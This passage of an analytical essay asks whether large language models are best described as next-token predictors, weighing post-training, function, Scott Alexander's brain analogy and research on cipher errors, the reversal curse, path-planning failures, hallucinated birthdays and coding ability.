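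A defender of the label can answer that reinforcement learning also works by raising and lowering token probabilities. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the simplest version of the procedure has the same mathematical form as pretraining, except that the training text is the model's own correct answers. On this view, the model learns to predict what a successful answer would contain. But those answers did not exist until the model wrote them and the checker approved them, so the model is not predicting existing text. The defender has to widen the definition to include this case, and a definition that wide would also count a winning chess program as a predictor of winning moves.

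A post-trained chatbot is therefore only partly a next-token predictor in the training sense. The share of computing used for reinforcement learning does not show how large that part is, because a short period of training can change some behaviour a great deal and leave other behaviour unchanged.

Some critics think the part that doesn't fit the label "next-token predictor" is too small to matter. A commenter on Piper's column wrote that almost all the information in a language model is already in the base model. Piper had written that almost all of the intelligent behaviour we see comes from work done after pretraining. Both could be right, because a model can contain a fact without tending to give it as an answer.

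Piper's examples are about disposition, or how a model tends to respond. When Piper asked the base version of GPT-2 to say in iambic pentameter who was president in 1880, it continued with a story about a Mrs. Taylor and an old letter. Claude, a post-trained chatbot, wrote a poem that named Rutherford B. Hayes. The comparison exaggerates the effect of post-training because GPT-2 is also a far weaker model, as Piper acknowledges. Larger base models can often answer a question placed at the end of a list of answered questions, which suggests that they have much of the ability before post-training.

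Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't add a removable layer on top of a neutral core, because they change the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge and skills. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the changes are large. In Lin's own case study, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, refusals on political subjects come partly from the model's parameters and partly from separate filters in the official app. Independent groups have retrained the model to answer such questions while keeping its ability to reason, so even the refusals in its parameters were fairly easy to remove.

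DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to develop R1's reasoning, and the groups that removed the refusals left that reasoning intact. So we have to ask how much pretraining contributed to each property of a chatbot, rather than whether post-training as a whole is thin. A reader who replied to Boris the Brave defends the label in roughly this way. The reader says that people who call models next-token predictors mean that many shortcomings, such as very uneven skills that depend on the available training data, come from the large role of next-token prediction in development. According to the reader, these people don't deny that reinforcement learning exists.

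### What the system is for

Grzankowski and colleagues, in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give an argument that does not depend on how much post-training changes. They start with an even more reductive claim, that a language model is just a number cruncher because all it does is linear algebra. Nobody is tempted to say this. They think the reason is that developers adjust the numbers to make the system better at predicting tokens, and that this objective makes it a token predictor as well as a number cruncher.

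After pretraining, developers train the system further to make it better at answering questions, giving advice or telling jokes. If optimising it to predict tokens made it more than a number cruncher, then by the same reasoning this further training makes it more than a token predictor.

Using a thing for a new purpose doesn't by itself change its function, which they illustrate with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and the manufacturer started to sell it as a toy and improve it as one, with colours and moulds. It is now a toy. They call WD-40 "just a water displacer", however well it lubricates. By their account, the company developed it to displace water from machine parts and has not changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, though many people use it as a lubricant. Language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers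 have both put them to new uses and altered them to suit those uses.

The thin-layer objection has little force against this argument. Adding colour changed Play-Doh only slightly, but it counted towards a new function because the manufacturer added it for the new use. Likewise, a small amount of post-training could give a language model a new function.

The argument helps us decide what standards to hold a chatbot to, because a thing's function determines what it should do and what counts as a failure. But it explains much less about how the chatbot works. Play-Doh dries out in the open air because of its ingredients, and it would do so whether we called it a toy or a cleaner. Similarly, a critic could accept that a chatbot is for answering questions and still maintain that its errors come from the way it learned to predict text.

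The table classifies the systems discussed so far. As in Grzankowski and colleagues' work, a system's purpose depends on what its developers optimised it to do.

| System | Output sense | Training sense | Is its purpose to predict the next token? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase-counting model in a phone keyboard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freshly pretrained language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post-trained chatbot | Yes | In part | No, it is for answering questions and similar tasks |
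| Diffusion language model | Not as people usually run it | No | No, it is for filling in whole passages |
| Calculator that writes one digit at a time | Yes | No | No |
| Device that guesses digits | Yes | No | No |

These verdicts apply to a network and the software that picks its tokens, but many products include more than that. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to databases of genetic information. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin observes that GeneGPT changes the system without changing the predictor. So a person who explains a product's behaviour by calling it a next-token predictor may be describing only one of its components.

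### A job or a species?

Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* starts from Piper's column, but his argument, unlike hers, doesn't depend on what happens after pretraining. He argues that we can't infer what goes on inside a system from the fact that prediction shaped it, and gives the human brain as an example.

He compares people and language models at several levels:

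| Level | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What set up the learning process | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| The most powerful learning process | Predicting the next piece of sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What the learning produced | A model of the world, and ordinary thinking | Probably also a model of the world |
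| How the material carries it out | Cells that track location with doughnut-shaped patterns of activity | Networks that track position in a line with helix-shaped patterns |

Human beings evolved through selection for reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. A monk can even use a brain that evolved to promote reproduction to take a vow of celibacy. Alexander thinks it is a similar mistake to infer from a model's training on next-token prediction that it works internally by guessing which token often follows another.

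His evidence about the internal workings comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The network has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains, and it represents the possible counts along a winding curve in about six dimensions. Using a separate dimension for each count would take a hundred or more, while a single dimension couldn't distinguish neighbouring counts precisely enough. The network then compares the current length with the expected length by, in effect, rotating one curve against another, rather than by looking up how often a line break follows the last token.

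The comparison with the brain relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. Alexander writes that neuroscientists increasingly regard it as a key organising principle, and he calls it a very close but not exact analogue of next-token prediction. The theory is influential but contested. One well-known objection is that an animal whose brain only reduced prediction errors should look for a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders reply that animals have built-in expectations, such as being fed, that a dark room would soon fail to meet. Critics answer that this broadens the word "prediction" to include wanting things, much as a defender of "next-token predictor" broadens it to include rewards.

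There is also good evidence that brains learn in other ways. Some dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it received, which resembles reinforcement learning more than the prediction of sights and sounds. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, similarly objected that people don't only predict what they will say next, but also produce it, judge it before they say it, and have motives for saying it. Alexander could accept this, since he claims only that prediction is the most powerful of the brain's learning processes, but the comparison becomes weaker the more the other processes matter.

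Even if predictive coding is correct, sensory input differs from text. A person who misjudges a tiger may be bitten, and a person who is unsure what is behind a door can open it. Nothing a language model does during pretraining affects which text comes next, and it receives only what has already been written down or otherwise recorded. Alexander acknowledges that the specific prediction tasks can lead to important differences between people and models. A critic can therefore accept the comparison between the two and still argue that predicting text produces a poorer understanding of the world than predicting sights, sounds and pain.

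The comparison is also weakest for the output sense. A language model explicitly produces a list of probabilities for the next token every time it runs. By the chain rule, one could in principle describe anybody's speech with such lists, but it doesn't follow that the brain produces them. So Alexander's claim that people are predictors on the same levels as AI is plausible at most for how people learn.

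His main conclusion survives these objections because it doesn't depend on the theory of the brain. Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a system that does something else internally. *against llm reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion without comparing models to people. It argues that training on next-token prediction profoundly shapes what models write but doesn't tell us how they function. But if the training objective can't show that a model's internal workings are shallow, it also can't show that they amount to what Alexander calls "good, normal thinking". The study of line breaks is better evidence about those workings, but only for one narrow task.

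Next-token prediction can still explain what a model does if we call it a job. In Lavin's example, Marisol is making a pot because she is a potter, and that is a job. But knowing that she is a potter tells us little about how she thinks or whether she can also play chess. Grzankowski and colleagues would go further than Alexander and say that next-token prediction is no longer a chatbot's whole job, because its developers later optimised it for answering questions.

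## Errors that being a next-token predictor explains

The best case for explaining a language model's behaviour by its being a next-token predictor comes from four kinds of error that researchers have linked to next-token prediction: answers that drift towards common text, facts that a model can recall in only one direction, failures to plan a simple route, and invented details such as birthdays. Researchers have proposed how predicting text could lead to each error, so the explanation is more than a label. It is harder to tell whether "next-token predictor" is the right kind to name.

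### Answers that drift towards common text

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers. Someone who knows the procedure can decode any sentence, however strange.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that a system trained to predict internet text would do better when the correct answer is itself probable text, even if probability has nothing to do with the task. To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped in unlikely words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words of the altered sentences. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

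| Task | More probable case | Accuracy | Less probable case | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding rot-13 | Ordinary sentence as the answer | 51% | Shuffled sentence as the answer | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Ordinary sentence as the answer | 97% | Improbable answer | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Usual version of Pig Latin | 42% | Rare version | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Ordinary sentence as the input | 21% | Improbable input | 11% |

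The wrong answers were often fluent. Given a message encoded with a shift of 12, which is much rarer online than a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, which tells us how to combine evidence with what we already expect:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

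The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. If the network decoded perfectly, only one answer would fit and the second factor would make no difference. But suppose the network's reading of the letters favours the correct sentence over a wrong one by only 20 to 1, and the wrong sentence is 100 times as common. The odds are then 20 to 100, so the correct sentence gets a probability of one in six. If the reading favoured the correct sentence by 10,000 to 1, its probability would be 99%. (These numbers are imaginary, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks calculate the two factors separately.)

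On this account, models should be less biased toward common text as they get better at the task itself. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step. o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable, and it used more tokens on the improbable ones. The rarity of the task mattered much less than it had for earlier models, and o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words. Task rarity mattered again when the tasks were harder, for instance when o1 had to put lists in reverse alphabetical order and every word began with "i".

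*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports a similar gap for GPT-4o, another OpenAI model of that period. In December 2024, the model decoded all the English texts encoded with a shift of three, but only 28% of the texts made of nonsense words.

All of these systems are now old. Tests on newer ones have mostly looked for the same tendency to give familiar answers by using questions where the familiar answer is wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models that accept images counted the legs in pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and were right about 2% of the time.

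Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, built two versions of a football database, one with real facts and one that gave countries new capitals, clubs new stadiums and players new birth dates. They gave each model 214 matched pairs of questions, with the relevant tables in the prompt. When the answer was in a single table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions. It did 10 points worse on the altered version when it had to combine tables, and 19 points worse when it also had to, for example, compare or sort records. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had a smaller drop on these hardest questions, from 94.6% to 89.2%. This pattern fits the calculation above, because a familiar answer has more influence when the evidence is harder to work out.

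The same thing can happen with everyday choices. Walking to a nearby place is usually sensible, but not to a car wash, because the car needs to be there. Models averaged 40% on such puzzles in *BrainBench* (2026). *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used 500 scenarios in which a tempting shortcut conflicts with something in the prompt. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek-chat. The researchers could not see the models' training data, so they do not claim that the shortcut's frequency caused every error.

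It is harder to show that rare tasks are difficult because they are rare. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five models 80 programming problems to solve in ordinary languages and in five deliberately strange ones. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but none solved more than about 11% in any of the strange languages. The code-sharing site GitHub had about 685,000 projects tagged Python and only 2,028 tagged Brainfuck, the most popular of the five. But the inventors of these languages also made them hard to use, and rarity doesn't predict which of the five was hardest. Models did best in Befunge-98, which had 86 projects, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which had 125. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes how AI agents cope with four of the same languages by metaprogramming, or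 writing programs that write or transform other programs.

Changing models' internal activity also suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of several open models that correlates with how common a token is. Removing it moved the models towards rarer words, but making a common wrong answer less likely doesn't supply the knowledge needed for the right one. The removal recovered the correct answer in at most 5.4% of failures, compared with up to 2.1% for a random change of the same size.

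"It got the cipher wrong because it is a next-token predictor" is an informative explanation, because the definition of a next-token predictor includes nothing about ciphers or common sentences, and Bayes' rule connects the definition to the error. The explanation depends on the model having been trained to predict the next token, rather than on its producing output one token at a time, since a calculator that writes its answers one digit at a time has no preference for common numbers. But the kind is too narrow, because BERT, diffusion models and people also learn which text is common. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which used Dutch word puzzles, the association between how common an answer was and how often solvers got it right was 0.45 for language models and 0.34 for humans. The kind also can't explain why DeepSeek-chat made ten times as many errors as Gemini on the everyday scenarios.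 The more exact kind is a system that has learned how common different answers are and is unsure what the evidence implies.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can also say who directed the film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that language models often can't do this with facts from their training. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions of celebrities, paired them at random so that no model could already know the facts, and trained models on the resulting sentences, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the team then gave a model the description, the correct name was no more likely to follow than a random one.

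The penalty used in training suggests why. Training on the sentence about Barrington raises the probability of "director" after "Daphne Barrington is the", and the probability of the film's title given the words before it. The name comes first, so the network never has to predict it from the film. Training therefore improves P(film | name) without directly improving P(name | film).

Someone who knew how often each name and film occurred could calculate the second probability from the first by Bayes' rule, but nothing in the training procedure makes the network do this. A chatbot that has the sentence in its prompt can usually answer in both directions, even though it still produces one token at a time, so the problem lies in what the network learned rather than in how it generates text.

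If this account is right, changing how models are trained should reduce these errors, and two studies found that it does. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

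Diffusion language models offer another comparison. They learn to fill in hidden tokens, so they sometimes have to predict a name from the description that follows it. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced one such model, LLaDA, and tested it alongside other models on poetry. Given one line, each model had to produce either the next line or the previous one.

| Model | Type | Next line | Previous line | Difference |
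| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Autoregressive | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Autoregressive | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 points |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | Diffusion | 48.8% | 42.4% | 6.4 points |

LLaDA's scores on the next line and the previous line are much closer together, as one would expect if the direction of training matters. But they are close mostly because LLaDA did poorly on the next line. On the previous line, it beat Qwen2.5 by only 4.4 points. The models also differed in training data and compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diffusion. And poetry is a special case, because people who know a poem by heart also tend to find the next line easier than the previous one.

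Later work found that diffusion models have the problem too. *DiffER* (2026) reports that a diffusion model with 92% accuracy on a basic test did worse when the researchers reworded the questions or reversed the facts. About 27% of its errors came from breaking up names that span several tokens. The paper concludes that overcoming the curse requires suitable training methods and data as well as a different architecture. One possible reason is that filling in a missing name at the start of a familiar sentence is not the same as answering a new question that puts the film first. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) raises another possibility, that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have trouble keeping track of which pieces of information belong to the same thing, an ability called binding.

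Models show the reversal curse mostly because they have practised recalling a fact in only one direction. "Next-token predictor" is informative here too, and next-token training could plausibly lead to the error, but this kind includes some models that largely avoid the error and excludes others that make it. Golovneva and colleagues' models learned by predicting the next token and largely escaped the curse, while diffusion models did not learn that way and still have some of it. Explaining the error by the direction of practice also tells a developer to change the order in which the model meets the fact.

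### Routes that need planning from the end

Errors on rare sentences and one-way facts both involve gaps in a model's training. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) reports a failure that remains even after extensive training on the exact task being tested.

Their puzzle is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. A small version might look like this:

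- Connections: 8→5, 4→7, 2→9, 1→8, 7→2, 4→1
- Start: 4
- Goal: 9
- Answer: 4, 7, 2, 9

The only difficult step is the first, where the path can go from 4 to either 7 or 1. The easy way to choose is to work backwards from 9, because only 2 leads to 9, only 7 leads to 2, and only 4 leads to 7.

A model can miss this solution because of teacher-forcing, the usual way of training on next-token prediction. At each position, the network receives the correct answer up to that point and predicts the next token. In the example, learning goes wrong as follows:

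1. The network sees "4, 7" and has to predict 2. It only needs to find the connection that begins with 7 and copy the number at the other end.
2. It sees "4, 7, 2" and can find 9 in the same way. Neither step requires it to look at the goal.
3. The network soon learns this shortcut, and the penalty for the later tokens falls almost to zero. They no longer push it towards the backward solution.
4. Only the choice between 7 and 1 is left to teach the network to work backwards. A partly correct method usually gives a useless answer, so the network gets no credit for being close.

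To see why the last step is so hard, suppose the solution takes five operations in a row, with ten to choose from at each stage. There are 100,000 combinations, and only the complete solution reliably lowers the penalty. If the network had been made to work out the whole path without help, it could have learned one operation from each later token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. They trained three models on up to 200,000 of these puzzles: a small GPT model, the larger GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models learned the training answers perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape they did about as well as picking an arm at random. With five arms, they were right about a fifth of the time.

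Two further tests support the explanation. Models given a randomly chosen first step followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Models trained to write the path from the goal back to the start were much more accurate, even if they had learned nothing else. Each token in the reversed path follows from the one before it, so there is no difficult first choice.

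The models that solve the reversed version also write one token at a time, so being a next-token predictor in the output sense does not explain the failure. A more familiar objection to next-token predictors is that errors accumulate in their output. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. That calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the model never corrects them, and that it has learned to predict each token well. The last assumption is false in the star puzzle, where the model fails immediately because it never learned the first step.

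The researchers also tried to remove the shortcut directly by replacing the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless symbol, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not even learn the training answers. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that the method was inconsistent but still counts it as evidence against teacher-forcing. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that the model always sees the correct beginning in training, but if it never learned the first step, it has to continue from its own mistake in use.

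It is less clear how often this happens outside the puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn how a backstory resolves a conflict without learning to plan the backstory, but they did not test this. A chatbot that can write out its reasoning can also avoid the problem by tracing the path backwards before it answers.

Of the four errors, this is the one that being a next-token predictor best explains. The definition of a next-token predictor doesn't mention planning, researchers have tested each step of the explanation, and the failure occurs in two different architectures. But the models that learned to write the path backwards are also next-token predictors, so being one can't explain why they succeeded where the others failed. The more exact kind is a model trained to continue correct beginnings on a task whose first step depends on its last.

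Copying errors look similar but have a different cause. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings such as long runs of zeros and ones. All three often made mistakes, and made more when the string was more repetitive. The researchers suggest that the models find their place by looking for a similar stretch earlier in the text, which works badly when many stretches look alike. They trace this to positional encoding, the method that gives a network each token's position. With a new encoding that arranges text in rows and columns, a tiny model copied perfectly at up to a thousand times the length of its training examples. That model was still a next-token predictor, so being one does not explain the original errors.

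### Facts that follow no pattern

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from their name. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The false dissertation titles are more elaborate versions of the same error.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a base model will make such errors, even if its training text contains no false statements. They connect writing true statements with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is true. In this test, half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Roughly, a model produces errors at least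 twice as often as it fails this test:

err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_test is the share of test statements it misjudges. |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false plausible statements, and the cut-off is 1/|E|. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the source text.

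Suppose the text consists only of statements of 1,000 people's birthdays, with each person's birthday stated equally often. Of the possible statements, 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false. A model has learned 500 of the birthdays. It mentions everyone equally often, but for the other 500 people it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

- Each birthday it knows has a probability of 1/1,000. This is above the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the model accepts the statement.
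- Every statement about the other 500 people has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cut-off. The model rejects them all, including the 500 true ones.
- It therefore misjudges half of the true statements and none of the false ones, so err_test is 0.25.
- The accepted statements make up half of the text and half of the model's output, so δ is zero.

The bound is 2 × 0.25 − 1,000/364,000, or 49.7%. The model's actual error rate is 49.9%, because half of its statements are about people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, and 364 out of 365 of those statements are wrong.

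The model could avoid every error by mentioning only the 500 people it has learned about. It would then give the accepted statements a total probability of 1, although they make up only half of the text, so δ would be 0.5 and the bound would no longer require any errors. But this model would predict text badly, and its penalty would be infinite if a new text mentioned anyone else's birthday. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards guessing in proportion to its uncertainty.

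To estimate how many facts a model will not know, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions ten birthdays: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so Turing's estimate of the chance that the next mention is of someone new is 20%. The facts that appear once are a measure of how many the text leaves out. If sr is this share and N is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability the error rate for birthdays satisfies

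err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

This version allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". Its correction terms make a large difference unless N is very large, as the table shows for a calibrated model (δ = 0) and an sr of 20%. People often leave these terms out when they summarise the result, saying that if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model will get at least 20% wrong.

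| Training examples (N) | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | None |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a similar result for a setting without questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the 2023 bound also gives no guarantee when the training text is too large compared with the number of possible statements missing from it. An additional assumption about the probabilities removes this limit.

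None of this mathematics depends on next-token prediction. The proof uses only the probabilities of complete statements, so it doesn't matter whether the model writes them from left to right, fills in blanks or assigns each statement an energy. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis is not limited to next-word predictors, and they note that human speakers also produce one word at a time. A diffusion model that fits the text equally well would have to make the same kinds of error. Someone who says that a base model invented a birthday because it is a next-token predictor has therefore named too narrow a kind of model.

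The category also includes systems that don't make these errors. Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise returns "I don't know". If it outputs its answers one token at a time, it is a next-token predictor in the output sense.

Chatbots could move in the same direction, since post-training can change how a model behaves when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models how confident they need to be to answer and scoring them accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. A guess with a 35% chance of being right would then score 0.35 − 0.65 × 9 = −5.5 points on average, while "I don't know" would score zero.

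The birthday argument also doesn't cover every false statement. Some errors happen because a model is badly suited to the task. A model that uses only the previous two words has the same input, "out of", after both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so if the two are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 gave two or three as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one. Other errors happen when a model has the facts but fails to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that models could confuse two scientists even when they answered separate questions about each one correctly. Putting both scientists' full profiles in the prompt almost eliminated these errors.

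A language model invents a birthday because it is the kind of model that fits the distribution of its training text well, lacks the particular fact, and answers anyway. Most base models belong to this kind because of their pretraining. Whether a chatbot belongs to it depends largely on how its developers reward it for answering "I don't know".

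## Whether the category explains what models can do

Almost any base model will make up a stranger's birthday when asked for it, but next-token predictors differ greatly in what they can do. Programming is a good example, because the systems tried on it range from simple counting programs to the largest networks of 2026.

Goldberg's *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models* (2015) describes an n-gram model that counts runs of letters instead of phrases. In Shakespeare's works, "ello" is followed by "w" 82% of the time, as in "fellow". With four letters of context the model writes something close to English, and with ten its output can pass for Shakespeare at a glance. When Goldberg trained it on Linux source code with 20 letters of context, it produced plausible lines but could not keep the brackets and indentation in order.

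Small neural networks did better. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained networks with about 10 million parameters on Linux code for several days. The code they generated usually had matching brackets and proper indentation, but it used undefined variables, and one function checked whether a quantity was equal to itself. Karpathy did not expect the code to compile into a program that a computer could run.

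In November 2026 an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, more than 1,000 Fable agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the resulting system boots. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models of 2015, which couldn't test their code as Fable's agents could. But all three models are next-token predictors in the output sense (for the two older ones, a token is a single character), so being one can't explain why Fable writes working software and the others do not.

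Current models also differ from one another. The Decoder reported results from June 2026 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software problems from public projects. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* gives results from November on FrontierCode 2.0, a harder programming test.

| SWE-Bench Pro, June 2026 | Score | FrontierCode 2.0, November 2026 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
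| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% |

### Baseball, baking and genes

The same problem arises with two models that Grzankowski and colleagues imagine. Both predict tokens, but one is good only at baseball and the other only at baking. A defender of the category can name a narrower kind and say that the first model is good at baseball because it is a predictor of baseball text. This explains the difference, just as being a pine explains why one tree died and the cedar beside it lived. But the narrower label adds only a description of the training data, so the explanation must come from the data.

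Grzankowski and colleagues propose that language models are next-token predictors and also "token network mapping devices". They mean that a network learns which tokens go together across whole sentences and paragraphs, and draws on these associations whenever it predicts a token. It can do so because attention, a part of the transformer, makes information from many earlier tokens available at once. This better explains how a model writes a coherent paragraph. However, the baseball model and the baking model are both token network mapping devices, so the longer name doesn't explain the difference between them without specifying which associations each has learned.

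Grzankowski and colleagues also compare the "just" claim with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams proposed in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularised. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. They object that genes have to work together in a genome, and that an organism's development also depends on its environment and on how its cells are arranged. They prefer David Hull's distinction between replicators, which get copied, and interactors, which interact with their environment and so determine which replicators succeed. In their analogy, tokens correspond to genes and finished sentences to organisms, so someone who looks only at how a model adds one token after another will miss the organisation of the whole.

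Grzankowski and colleagues think the resemblance is more than superficial, because a simple model of learning by reinforcement has the same mathematics as natural selection. Suppose a learner chooses between responses A and B in proportion to their weights, which both start at 1. In each round A succeeds and its weight doubles, while B's stays the same. The chance of choosing A rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 4/5. Suppose instead that a population starts with equal numbers of types A and B, and in each generation every A leaves two offspring and every B leaves one. A's share of the population rises through the same values.

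This fits reinforcement learning much better than pretraining. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct token every time, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, as *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) describes. In reinforcement learning, the success of a whole answer affects all its tokens, much as an organism's fate determines which genes get copied.

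The biology is also more disputed than the analogy suggests. Grzankowski and colleagues cite selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread by copying themselves even when this disrupts the genome, as a reason to study selection at both levels. But supporters of the gene's-eye view often consider these elements some of their best evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a failed reduction in biology would not by itself show that one fails for language models. The baseball and baking example is the stronger argument, and it doesn't depend on the analogy.

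### Whether predicting well is enough

A more favourable version of the claim explains a model's abilities by how well it predicts. On this version, Fable writes better software than Karpathy's network because it predicts text far better. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave an argument for this in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that a system trained to predict what people write might match human performance but not surpass it.

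Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". Text has its statistical patterns because people with thoughts, feelings and ideas wrote it. To compress those patterns, a network has to learn what in the world produces them. A network that understood people well enough could then extrapolate to what an imaginary person with mental ability far greater than ours would do.

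Multiplication shows why compression might lead to understanding. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A network could in principle store every product, but a method of multiplying takes up much less room and also works for pairs missing from the training text.

Pietsch supports Sutskever's conclusion with an account of how the learning might work. In the method of difference, a researcher changes one circumstance at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Text contains similar contrasts. "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it" often continues with "shattered". Replacing "the stone floor" with "a pillow" makes "shattered" much less likely, while mentioning the colour of the glass makes little difference. Pietsch argues that training on enormous amounts of varied text picks out the words that matter, and that the resulting structure matches the world if the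 texts are well chosen. However, a network in pretraining can't decide what to vary, as an experimenter can, so it depends on the contrasts that writers happened to supply.

Sutskever's argument is weakest on how well a model must predict before it needs understanding. Goldberg's model predicts letters well enough to imitate Shakespeare for a line or two, yet it contains only counts. A low average penalty doesn't guarantee understanding either. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token text is the answer to a hard problem, and a network gives the right answer and a wrong one a probability of one half each. This adds 0.69 to the penalty for that token but only 0.0007 to the average, so a network can predict text very well and still be unable to solve the problem.

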